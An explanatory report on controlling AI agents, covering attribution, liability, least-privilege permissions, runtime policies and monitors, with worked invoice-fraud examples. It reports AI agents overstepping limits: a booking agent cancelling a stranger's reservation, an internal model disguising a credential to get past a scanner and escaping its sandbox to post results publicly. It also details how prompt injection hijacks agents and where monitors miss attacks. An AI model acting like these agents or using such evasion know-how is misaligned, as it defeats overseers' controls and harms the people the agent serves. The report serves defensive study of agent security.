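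A reviewer who searches this log for failed logins, unknown accounts or refused requests will find nothing. Detection software may not help much, since developers usually tune it to recognise normal behaviour and the agent is doing its normal job. In the scenario, other agents also trust the procurement agent's output. If one of them pays a supplier under an altered contract, the payment will also look legitimate in the log. The company may not discover the fraud until a supplier complains or someone compares the payments with the original contracts.

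Recording whose authority an agent is using can prevent some of these attacks. The insider who asked the patching agent to delete firewall logs was not in the privileged IT group. If the file system had checked the insider's permissions as well as the agent's, it would have refused the deletion. The same check might not stop the procurement attack, because the attacker's requests come from a tool within the agent's workflow. The agent is still working for the company, and the company is allowed to change its contracts.

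### Penalties may not deter an agent

Attribution deters some people from causing harm because they know they may be caught. An employee who steals risks dismissal, prosecution and a bad reputation. Kolt doubts that any of these would deter an AI agent, which does not by default value money, freedom or its standing with others.

Kolt adds that penalties may address the wrong problem. Human agents often cause harm because of their motives, as when a chief executive puts personal gain ahead of the shareholders, whereas AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence. If an AI customer service agent gives wrong information about an unfamiliar policy, it has no disloyal motive that a fine could counter.

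A developer could try to build agents that care about penalties, but Kolt sees dangers in this. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

Companies have no feelings, but fines affect how they behave because they act through managers who can lose their bonuses or their jobs. An agent has no such people inside it, so a penalty can change its behaviour only if a developer has trained it to take penalties into account. Cancelling instance 0412's credential stops that instance from doing further damage, but the other copies run the same model and may well respond to the same fraudulent email in the same way.

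### The case for putting identity first

Supporters of an identity-first approach can accept all of this and still argue that no other control works without identity. Suppose the company runs three agents on one API key. The invoice agent submits payments, a support agent reads customer records, and a reporting agent reads the ledger. The key has to permit all three kinds of work, so the reporting agent can also submit payments. If an alert shows that the key was used to request customer records at 3 a.m., the operator can't tell whether the support agent is doing its job or another agent has gone wrong. The operator also can't cancel the key without stopping all three agents.

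A control that treats one agent differently from another needs a reliable way to tell them apart. Most useful controls are of this kind, because agents do different jobs and seldom all go wrong at once. Some controls do work without identity. For example, a bank can refuse any payment above €10,000 whoever requests it, and an operator can switch off the server on which all the agents run.

Identity is necessary, but it would be sufficient only if properly identified agents never did anything unacceptable. Separate credentials would stop the reporting agent from submitting payments, but they would not stop the invoice agent from submitting a fraudulent payment, since submitting payments is its job.

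The gym case partly supports the identity-first position. If the booking software had checked that each cancellation came from the member who held the place, the agent's request would have failed. That check combines identity with a rule that members may cancel only their own places. But an agent could follow that rule and still act unacceptably, for example by reserving a place in every class under Andrew's own name and leaving other members without one.

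NIST, which argues for identity as the foundation, acknowledges that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exceed them by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten credential. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to such risks in July, after models in an OpenAI test accessed Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers.

### When liability makes owners more careful

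Attribution can also prevent harm indirectly. If records show whose agent caused a loss, the victim can make a claim against the owner, and an owner who expects to pay has a reason to take more care. Kolt gives this incentive as one of the two main goals of liability, alongside compensating the victim.

Suppose a company's agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a supplier to lose €500,000. A safeguard that costs €10,000 a year would reduce the chance to 1%. It would prevent an average of €20,000 of losses a year, so it is worth buying from society's point of view. For the company, that depends on how much of the loss it expects to pay.

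| Circumstances | Average yearly saving to the company | Is the €10,000 safeguard worth it to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier can always prove whose agent caused the loss | €20,000 | Yes |
| The supplier can prove it three times in four | €15,000 | Yes |
| The supplier can prove it one time in four | €5,000 | No |
| The supplier can always prove it, but the company has only €100,000 | €4,000 | No |

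Better attribution changes the company's decision if it raises the supplier's chance of proving the claim from one in four to three in four. It makes no difference to a company that couldn't pay the claim anyway, unless the law requires insurance. Small losses can also go uncompensated, because someone who loses a place in a gym class has little reason to sue, however good the evidence is.

The law also has to hold the right party liable. Several parties may have contributed to the harm, including the model's developer, the company that deployed the agent and the person who used it. Kolt suggests considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. If the deploying company has to pay for a fault that only the developer can fix, it might switch to another model, but it cannot fix the fault itself. Popovski wants organisations that deploy agents to name the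 individuals responsible for them, instead of passing responsibility up to the developer.

Agency law gives some support to claims against owners. In the United States, a principal can be liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for AI agents. But this liability normally covers only foreseeable harm, so an owner could argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Kolt questions whether this limit suits systems that are so hard to predict.

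Liability can even encourage carelessness. Under agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongdoing depends partly on how much control the principal has. If courts applied that principle unchanged to AI agents, owners could reduce their liability by supervising their agents less. Kolt finds a similar problem with holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones. Well-funded developers might stop building specialised agents and leave the work to companies with fewer resources, whose agents might be less safe.

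Criminal law may not settle whether the action was acceptable. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* identifies three offences in Australia's Criminal Code that cover conduct like the gym agent's, with maximum sentences of up to ten years in prison. Each requires proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew had asked the agent about a place in a class and learned of the cancellation only afterwards. IBTimes UK found no report of any charges.

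When liability works, it does so by leading owners to take precautions. A company that expects to pay for its invoice agent's mistakes might take away the agent's permission to change bank details, or have a clerk confirm each new account by phone.

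## How can an agent's permissions be limited to its task?

A company that takes away its invoice agent's permission to change bank details is applying the rule of least privilege. But according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. One reason is that each task comes from a user who may know nothing about security, and nobody else is there to write a narrower policy for it. An organisation that runs the same agent every day, however, can work out the permissions beforehand.

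### From a task to a set of limits

The owner starts by writing down the task. "Handle our invoices" could include chasing refunds and updating supplier records. "Pay invoices that match an open purchase order from an approved supplier" is much narrower, and someone can test each action against it.

Vague tasks also seem easier to hijack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates prompt injections, grouped banking tasks by how much they left for the agent to decide. Attacks on an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open tasks, 23.2% on the middle group and 13.9% on fully specified tasks. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

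The owner then lists the tools and data the task requires and sets limits on their use. The invoice agent's limits might look like this:

| Type of limit | Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read the invoice mailbox, look up suppliers and purchase orders, submit payments, write to the ledger | Changing a supplier's bank details |
| Data | Approved suppliers and open purchase orders | Reading payroll or customer records |
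| Parameters | The account must match the supplier record | Paying an account named in an email |
| Amount | €5,000 per payment | A single large loss |
| Rate | 300 payments an hour | A runaway loop |
| Duration | Until 6 p.m. the same day | Use of a stolen token overnight |

The system should refuse every action that is not on a list of permitted actions. A list of forbidden actions would work only if its author had anticipated every harmful action.

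Limits that look strict individually can still allow too much in combination. With limits of 300 payments an hour and €5,000 per payment, the agent could pay out €1.5 million in an hour, six times its usual €250,000. Adding a cap of €350,000 an hour would leave room for a busy morning and cut that maximum by more than three-quarters.

The payments service has to apply these limits to every call. Otherwise, a supplier removed from the approved list at noon could still receive a payment at 3 p.m.

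A check can also go out of date within a single action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that examines an agent's proposed actions before running them. The first version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get a harmless file cleared and then replace it with another. The system now checks the file's exact contents again just before running it.

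### Limits on individual payments

A firewall can allow an agent to connect to the payments service and to nothing else. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that this permission does not restrict which payments the agent may make. A request to pay €1,000 to a supplier and a request to pay €50,000 to a fraudster can go to the same address with the same credential. They differ only in the payload, the part of the request where the model has filled in the payee and the amount. To tell them apart, software has to read the payload and compare it with a rule.

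Ordinary OAuth scopes are often just as coarse. A token with the scope `submit-payment` permits any payment unless the service applies further rules. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a standard published in 2023 as RFC 9396, add a field for finer permissions, such as transferring €45 to a particular merchant. For one of the invoice agent's payments, the field might contain:

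```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1000.00" },
  "creditorName": "Supplier 881",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "account in supplier record" }
}]
```

The authorisation server attaches these details to the token, and the payments service compares them with the request. If an injected instruction makes the agent substitute another account, the request no longer matches the token and the service rejects the payment.

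This protection fails if the server accepts whatever details the agent asks for. A hijacked agent could request a token for the fraudster's account, and its payment would then match the token. The standard lets the server ask the user to consent to the details. Because the company handles 2,000 invoices a day, it would more likely have the server compare the details with the supplier record, which the agent cannot change.

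Each service also defines its own fields, so there is no standard way to tell whether one set of details permits more than another. Permission to write may include permission to read on one service but not on another. A draft by Zehavi (2026), *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, would let software look up which fields a service expects and learn from a refusal which details were missing.

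### Keeping the checks away from the agent

Some developers write the limits into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Jing tested this with three language models, telling each to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models still permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One treated the words "please execute this" as approval.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that enforces an agent's limits from a separate machine. The gateway has a list of allowed tools for each user's role and refuses calls to any other tool. It also checks arguments such as file paths, web addresses and recipients, and limits how often the agent may call each tool. The agent has no credentials for the gateway's machine, so a hijacked agent cannot rewrite the rules.

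An agent can still bypass a gateway by using its built-in tools. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in file, command and web tools left on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action without going through the gateway. The operator has to turn off or confine these tools.

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system limits the files, programs and network addresses that the agent's software can reach, whatever command the model writes. In Jing's tests, 30.8% of attacks succeeded against the other controls alone, and adding a sandbox cut this to 7.7%. Many of the attacks disguised a forbidden command, for example by referring to a protected file by another name. A rule that compares text can miss the disguise, but the operating system checks the file that the program tries to open.

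Jing's figure for the sandbox comes partly from a model of how it should behave. When Jing reran 66 of the attacks on the real sandbox, the overall success rate was almost the same, at 7.6%, but the results for individual attacks often differed.

Sandboxes also help keep agents from using credentials that people have left exposed. A narrow token does little to limit an agent that can read an administrator's key in a configuration file. In Kodathala's design, the agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway supplies it only after allowing the call, so the agent's machine doesn't need to store long-lived keys. The organisation still has to find and cancel any old keys left in shared documents and other systems.

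### Permissions that expire and shrink

Permissions tend to accumulate. Suppose someone lets the invoice agent edit supplier records for a weekend data migration, and nobody removes the permission afterwards. The agent still works on Monday, so nobody has a reason to notice the extra permission. NIST lists this build-up among the long-standing causes of overly broad access.

A task token expires with the task. For example, the server might give the agent a ten-minute token for one batch of invoices and check the agent's permissions again before issuing the next token. This only helps if the policy that sets the tokens' permissions stays narrow, so the owner also has to compare the permissions the agent holds with those it has used and remove the ones it no longer needs.

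A sub-agent should also have narrower permissions than the agent that started it. In the token exchange from Maria's example, a central server issues each narrower token. A draft by Niyikiza (2026), *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, would let the agent make the narrower token itself, without contacting a server.

In that design, a token lists the tools its holder may use and the arguments each tool will accept. The invoice agent might have a token that lets it look up suppliers and pay up to €5,000 until 10:30. It could then derive a token that lets a sub-agent pay supplier 881 up to €1,000 until 10:05. The payments service would verify every delegation back to the original issuer and refuse the sub-agent's token if it permitted more than the invoice agent's own. The original token can also limit how many times agents may delegate.

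Niyikiza posted the draft to a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A reviewer named Neil objected that the broader token remains valid after an agent derives a narrower one from it, and asked what would stop a sub-agent from reusing the broader one.

The draft is one person's proposal and will expire on 17 December 2026 unless Niyikiza renews or replaces it. A similar draft, the IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), is meant to converge with it. *Agent Delegation Chain* notes that an older format, macaroons, already lets holders narrow their own tokens, but that every service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key used to create it.

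Another group of drafts would pass a request's original purpose along a chain of services inside one organisation. API Evangelist's *Transaction Tokens* describes a short-lived token that carries the original requester's identity and the purpose of the request to each service. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends this to agents by having a token service issue a replacement token each time one agent hands over to another.

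### Rules that depend on earlier actions

The agent can get round a limit of €5,000 per payment by splitting a larger payment, as with the €12,000 invoice. If a fraudulent supplier that the company has already approved sends a €20,000 invoice, the agent could pay it in five instalments of €4,000.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, set out a formal model for rules that take an agent's earlier actions into account. They call the steps an agent has completed its path, and define a policy as a function that scores the next step before the agent takes it:

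π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

| Input | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's identity and registered details | Invoice agent, instance 0412 |
| P | The steps it has completed in this task | One payment of €4,000 to the supplier |
| s* | The action it proposes to take next | Another payment of €4,000 to the supplier |
| Σ | Relevant facts about all the organisation's agents | Payments that other instances have made to the supplier |

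The output is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. The same inputs must give the same output, so an auditor can reproduce the decision.

Ordinary access control is a special case of this model. It considers only the agent and the type of action, and returns 0 for permitted or 1 for forbidden. It therefore treats an email the same way whether or not the agent has just read confidential records.

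One of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies does distinguish these cases. The organisation gives each kind of data a sensitivity level, and the policy scores an outgoing email by dividing the highest level the agent has read by the highest level possible. If the highest level the agent has read is 4 out of 5, the email scores 0.8, but the same email scores 0 if the agent has read nothing sensitive. The software can keep a running record of the highest level so far, so it doesn't need to reread the whole path for each email.

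When several policies apply, the model combines their scores into the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Scores of 0.2 and 0.5, for example, combine to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The organisation then chooses which combined scores let the action pass, which pause it for a correction or a person's approval, and which block it. A drawback is that several low scores together might block an action that none of the policies would have blocked alone. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* uses a simpler method, in which the strictest verdict prevails and no later approval can extend what the agent is authorised to do.

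A rule on the running total per payee catches the split payment. Suppose the company allows no more than €5,000 a day to any one payee:

| Payment | Amount | Day's total if all go through | Limit per payment | Limit on the day's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4,000 | €4,000 | Allows | Allows |
| 2 | €4,000 | €8,000 | Allows | Blocks |
| 3 | €4,000 | €12,000 | Allows | Blocks |
| 4 | €4,000 | €16,000 | Allows | Blocks |
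| 5 | €4,000 | €20,000 | Allows | Blocks |

The company loses €4,000 instead of €20,000. But if five copies of the agent each make one payment and keep separate totals, no copy's total exceeds €4,000 and all five payments go through. The total therefore has to cover all the copies, which is what the shared facts in Σ are for.

If two copies check the total in the same second, both may find room for another payment. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation can miss violations when many agents act at once, because it updates the shared record with a delay. The payments service could avoid this by handling payments to the same payee one at a time.

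A fraudster could send one invoice a day, or use several supplier names. A weekly limit, or one that groups suppliers with the same owner, would catch more of these attempts. It would also delay more invoices from honest suppliers that send several in a week.

Some problems remain unsolved even in theory. An agent that could see its own scores might learn to plan steps that each score low but together achieve something forbidden. An agent can also write a program and run it as a single step, in which case the policy can't be applied to the program's individual actions unless the sandbox reports them separately.

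The paper reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, which is developing the implementation. The scores currently reflect how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet measured whether a score of 0.7 means a violation occurs 70% of the time.

### When an agent's needs are hard to predict

A fixed set of permissions can work well for an agent that pays invoices, because the task is repetitive. A general assistant is harder to limit. If a user asks it to carry out the to-do list in an email, nobody knows which tools it will need until it has read the email.

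Shi, He and colleagues (2025) designed *Progent* for tasks like this. A language model turns the user's request into a policy that at first permits only a search for Alice's email. Suppose the list in her email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to a workplace chat. The model then proposes adding permission to read those emails and post to the chat. A conventional program uses formal logic to compare the new policy with the old one. If the change only removes permissions, it takes effect at once. If it adds any, either a person has to approve it or it is accepted or rejected according to a setting chosen beforehand.

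One of the recent emails might contain an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the language model to propose permission to send email, the program will detect the addition. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of policy updates were additions, but if the invoice agent needed one update for each of its 2,000 daily invoices, that rate would still mean 120 approvals a day.

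Oswal and Cadeddu's system adds permissions more slowly. It refuses any type of action that nobody has defined, and records the attempt so that an operator can decide whether to define it. It keeps only one entry for each type of action so that an agent that repeatedly tries a refused action doesn't fill the log. The agent cannot finish a task that depends on the new action until the operator responds.

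Having an agent write a plan before it uses its tools can also help. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) gave four language models 100 ordinary requests, each with five different prompt injections. Attacks succeeded less often on three of the models when the agent planned first. But an agent that follows a plan may handle unexpected situations less well, and attacks still succeeded often enough that the paper called for stronger privilege controls.

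### Effects on security and usefulness

Several studies have measured how much limiting an agent's permissions reduces attacks and how much ordinary work it prevents. Two used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks, such as banking and booking travel, while some of the data they read contains malicious instructions.

| Study | Test | Successful attacks without the limits | Successful attacks with the limits | Effect on ordinary work |
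|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| Shi and colleagues | ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little change |
| Jing | 313 cases of computer operations, attacks and faults | 98.3% | 7.7% | 11.1% of harmless tasks wrongly refused |
| Kodathala | AgentDojo banking tasks | 7 harmful calls | None | Completion fell from 100% to 80% |

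Kodathala's test was so small that a single refusal caused the whole drop in completion. The agent tried to make a legitimate payment to a new payee and was refused because the payee was not on the allow list. A company would have the same problem with every new supplier until someone added it to the list.

Finer rules can restrict an agent while blocking less of its ordinary work. Shi and colleagues compared their system with one that could only allow or remove whole tools, and found that the coarser system blocked more ordinary work and stopped fewer attacks. If an agent has to email replies to customers, removing its email tool makes the task impossible, while leaving the tool unrestricted lets an attacker choose the recipient. A rule limiting who the agent can email avoids both problems.

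In Shi and colleagues' main results, the system automatically approved every addition to the policy, so the low attack rates show that the language model rarely proposed a harmful one. When a person reviewed the first policy and every addition, the attack rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. *Bounded Agents* (2026) later tested the system with hand-written policies alongside a rival design, and no attack succeeded against either.

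Those results may not hold against attackers who adapt. Shi and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *AutoDojo* tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that fewer than 10% of the standard attacks succeeded even without a defence. The attacks that *AutoDojo* generated still succeeded on 13.2% of banking tasks despite a filter meant to detect injected instructions. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, a larger loss than any in the table.

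Developers can also train a model to use less authority. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) measured how often a model completed a task without using excess authority. A model that refused all authority would score badly because it would fail most tasks. Training raised the score by 34.12 percentage points over the untrained model, which had the same least-privilege rules in its instructions. On a separate benchmark with unfamiliar tools, the trained model did no better than the untrained one under the default instructions. An agent trained this way still needs enforced limits but should run into them less often on familiar work.

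## What can monitoring detect, and can it detect it in time?

An agent with limited permissions can still misuse the ones it has, so the company also has to notice when the invoice agent submits a wrong payment.

Monitoring often uses the same records as an audit, but it has a deadline. An auditor can explain a mistaken payment two months later, but a monitor has to alert someone while they can still cancel it, or at least stop the agent from making another.

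How quickly monitoring must raise an alarm depends on the action. If the company's bank sends all payments at 6 p.m., an alarm at 5 p.m. is early enough to stop a payment the agent submitted at 10 a.m. If the bank pays instantly, an alarm ten seconds later is too late to stop that payment. The company also has to allow for the time it takes to halt the agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the company's targets for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages three teams, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

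Those two periods could add up to an hour, during which the invoice agent pays out €250,000. The company loses about €2,500 if a fault misdirects one payment in a hundred, or the whole €250,000 if a fraudster controls the agent and redirects every payment. A spending cap therefore also limits how much the company can lose when monitoring is slow.

### What a monitor can watch

| What it watches | Possible alarm about the invoice agent | What it can miss |
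|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A payment to a bank account that the agent changed a minute earlier | Harmful steps inside a program that the agent runs as one call |
| Data flows | Supplier records in an email to an outside address | Records that the agent has reworded or encoded |
| Identity and privilege changes | The agent gains permission to edit supplier records | Misuse of permissions it already had |
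| The model's written reasoning | A plan to split an invoice to stay under the payment limit | A plan that the model does not write down |
| The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally | A pattern similar to those in known cases of misbehaviour | Misbehaviour unlike the known cases |

Whoever runs the model can monitor its activations, reasoning, tool calls, data flows and privileges. A company that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to the activations and may receive only a summary of the reasoning, so it has to rely mainly on the other three.

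A monitor can also compare these sources with one another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend checking an agent's stated intentions against its behaviour, and its reports against system logs.

### How a monitor decides what is suspicious

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules, such as raising an alarm when a payment follows a change of bank details within 24 hours. That rule takes little computing power and would have caught the fraudulent supplier notice in the invoice example, but it would miss a fraudster who waited two days before sending the invoice.

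Anomaly detection software learns an agent's usual behaviour and reports departures from it. The invoice agent normally makes about 208 tool calls a minute, so a jump to 2,000 would set off an alarm even if nobody had predicted the cause. But the fraudulent payment of €1,000 would not stand out, because it was exactly the average amount, and a legitimate rush of invoices at the end of the year might look suspicious. If the agent is already misbehaving while the software is learning, the software will treat that misbehaviour as normal.

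A second language model can judge whether an action fits what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a monitor for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In one case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A fixed rule could forbid all deletions, but it could not check whether the user meant that job.

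Anthropic's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because the agent might use them to persuade the monitor to approve a bad action, and the results of tool calls, because they may contain injected instructions. When Anthropic added both, the monitor became worse at detecting actions that went beyond the user's wishes. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions users had plainly requested.

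Sub-agents complicate this because their instructions come from another agent but appear where a user's request normally would. A monitor that looked only at the sub-agent would treat the task as authorised by a person. Anthropic checks each task when the first agent hands it over, while the monitor can still compare it with what the user said, and checks the sub-agent's actions again before the results go back to the first agent.

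### Checking before or after an action

Anthropic's monitor holds an action until it has been checked, so it can prevent harm, but it also delays the agent. A half-second check on each of the invoice agent's roughly 50 calls per invoice would increase the time per invoice from 14.4 seconds to 39.4. An agent that handled one invoice at a time would then complete about 730 a day instead of 2,000. If only the call that submits the payment were checked, it would complete about 1,930.

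It makes sense to hold actions that are hard to reverse until they have been checked, and to check the others afterwards. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the user's project without a check by the second model, because programmers keep earlier versions of their files and can undo the edits. It holds most other actions for that check, including commands and requests to outside services.

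Some harm is visible only in a series of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a task for very long periods. The model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given, and a security scanner blocked the attempt because it used a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so the scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

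OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no detection rate. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the comparison with the original runs is approximate.

In another case, the same model had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, found one, and published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. An alarm from such a monitor during that hour could have prevented the publication. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the method and later used it.

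*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested checks before and during execution on simulated robots, over 1,000 randomised trials. Checks beforehand intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Monitoring during execution caught 61.3% of the violations that arose once an action was under way, while designs without it caught none. This suggests that a check beforehand cannot replace one during execution, at least for robots, whose surroundings can change halfway through a movement. The two percentages cover different failures, so they can't be used to judge which check is better.

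### The false-alarm problem

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose 10 of the invoice agent's 100,000 daily tool calls are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

A clerk who investigated every alarm would find more than a hundred false ones for each real one. Catching all 10 harmful calls would add only one true alarm, so a better detection rate would hardly help. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more, because there are 9,999 harmless calls for every harmful one.

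| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share that are real | Time to check all alarms at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 34 hours |
| 0.4% | 400 | 9 | 2.2% | 14 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 38 minutes |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, one clerk could investigate every alarm in less than an hour. The middle row uses the rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's monitor on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. An invoice agent does different work, so its monitor's rate could be higher or lower.

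Anthropic cut the share of harmless calls it wrongly flagged to 0.4% by checking in two stages. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls. The second stage reasoned about only the flagged calls and cleared those it judged harmless, but these included some that the first stage had been right to flag. In a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share missed after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

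If the invoice agent's monitor had the same rates, the second stage would cut false alarms from about 8,500 a day to 400 and miss about one more harmful call a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the missed call does. A company might accept missing a duplicate €1,000 payment, which it can probably recover, but not a leak of its customer list.

Checking fewer calls also reduces false alarms. If the monitor examined only the 2,000 calls that submit payments, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms a day. If all 10 harmful calls were payments, nearly a third of the alarms would be real. The monitor would no longer detect harm in the other 98,000 calls, so the company would need to be confident that those calls could do little damage.

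How disruptive a false alarm is also depends on what happens next. When Anthropic's monitor blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Programming tasks often have a safer alternative, but there is no substitute for paying an honest supplier's invoice, so a clerk has to release the payment if the monitor wrongly blocks it.

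### What developers have measured

A monitor's miss rate depends on the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a study in which each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests for permission. The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and the monitor missed 11%. Separately, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. The monitor missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

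The miss rates of 11% and 7% are lower than the 17% in the 52 real cases. One likely reason is that a planted command is easier to recognise as dangerous than a step the agent took to help the user. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it took a request to "clean up" proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

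A perfect test score can also be weak evidence that a monitor works. Anthropic paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models running with the monitor. But without the monitor, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so it had almost nothing to catch.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the sessions with the monitor and 6.3% of those where users approved actions by hand. This comparison is closer to ordinary use, but users chose their mode, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work, which would explain part of the difference.

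OpenAI has published more about how widely it monitors than about how often its monitors are right. Before the summer of 2026, it mainly monitored agents that its staff were using, including programming agents, and the main training runs for its most advanced models. It did not monitor every training run or other internal use in which a model had tools. It expanded its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

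In the new system, small detectors first inspect the model's activations for every token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. If a detector finds something suspicious, progressively more powerful models examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. In September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, it said it would also monitor all of its customers' use of the model with tools (*Safety overview*, 2026).

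Independent evidence is scarcer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists two three-week tests from 2026, one of Anthropic's internal monitoring and one of OpenAI's. Both tests found new vulnerabilities.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could plausibly have started a small one despite the safeguards, but could not have made it hard to shut down. The companies gave METR unusual access, including to the models' unedited reasoning, but they could withhold information from publication or leave the project without public notice. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected some of its decisions.

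### How far to trust the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. This can reveal what an agent plans to do. When OpenAI's internal model disguised the credential, it wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get past the scanner. A monitor that read the reasoning could have recognised the attempt without knowing anything about the disguise.

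But, like the reasons an agent gives in a log, this text may not match what causes the action. Training can make this worse. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, it may learn to write such reasoning while still misbehaving. Gizmodo reports that a 2025 paper with several authors from OpenAI called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI tries not to grade its models' reasoning during training, but it has accidentally done so with several models. It found no clear sign that this had made them harder to monitor, though it could not rule out hard-to-measure effects. It still expects that enough such training would make the reasoning less informative.

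A model's design can also reduce how much it writes. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a piece of text, so the model can do more of its work without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

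OpenAI said in September 2026 that Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or its reasoning may have made misbehaviour harder to detect. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely to break security and safety restrictions, which supports the first explanation.

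Anthropic's monitor avoids the problem by ignoring the agent's reasoning. It can block a harmful action however innocent the agent's explanation sounds, but it may let through a harmless-looking action that is part of a harmful plan. A monitor that reads the reasoning might catch that plan. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary, and a company could use both if it has access to the reasoning.

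### What monitors do not see

A monitor can check only the activity it can observe. If the invoice agent sends PDF files to an outside service that converts them to text, the company's monitor can see each request and the text that comes back, but not whether the service keeps a copy of the invoice or shares it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a compromised agent could use such a tool to leak data unnoticed, and that a faulty tool could do the same by accident.

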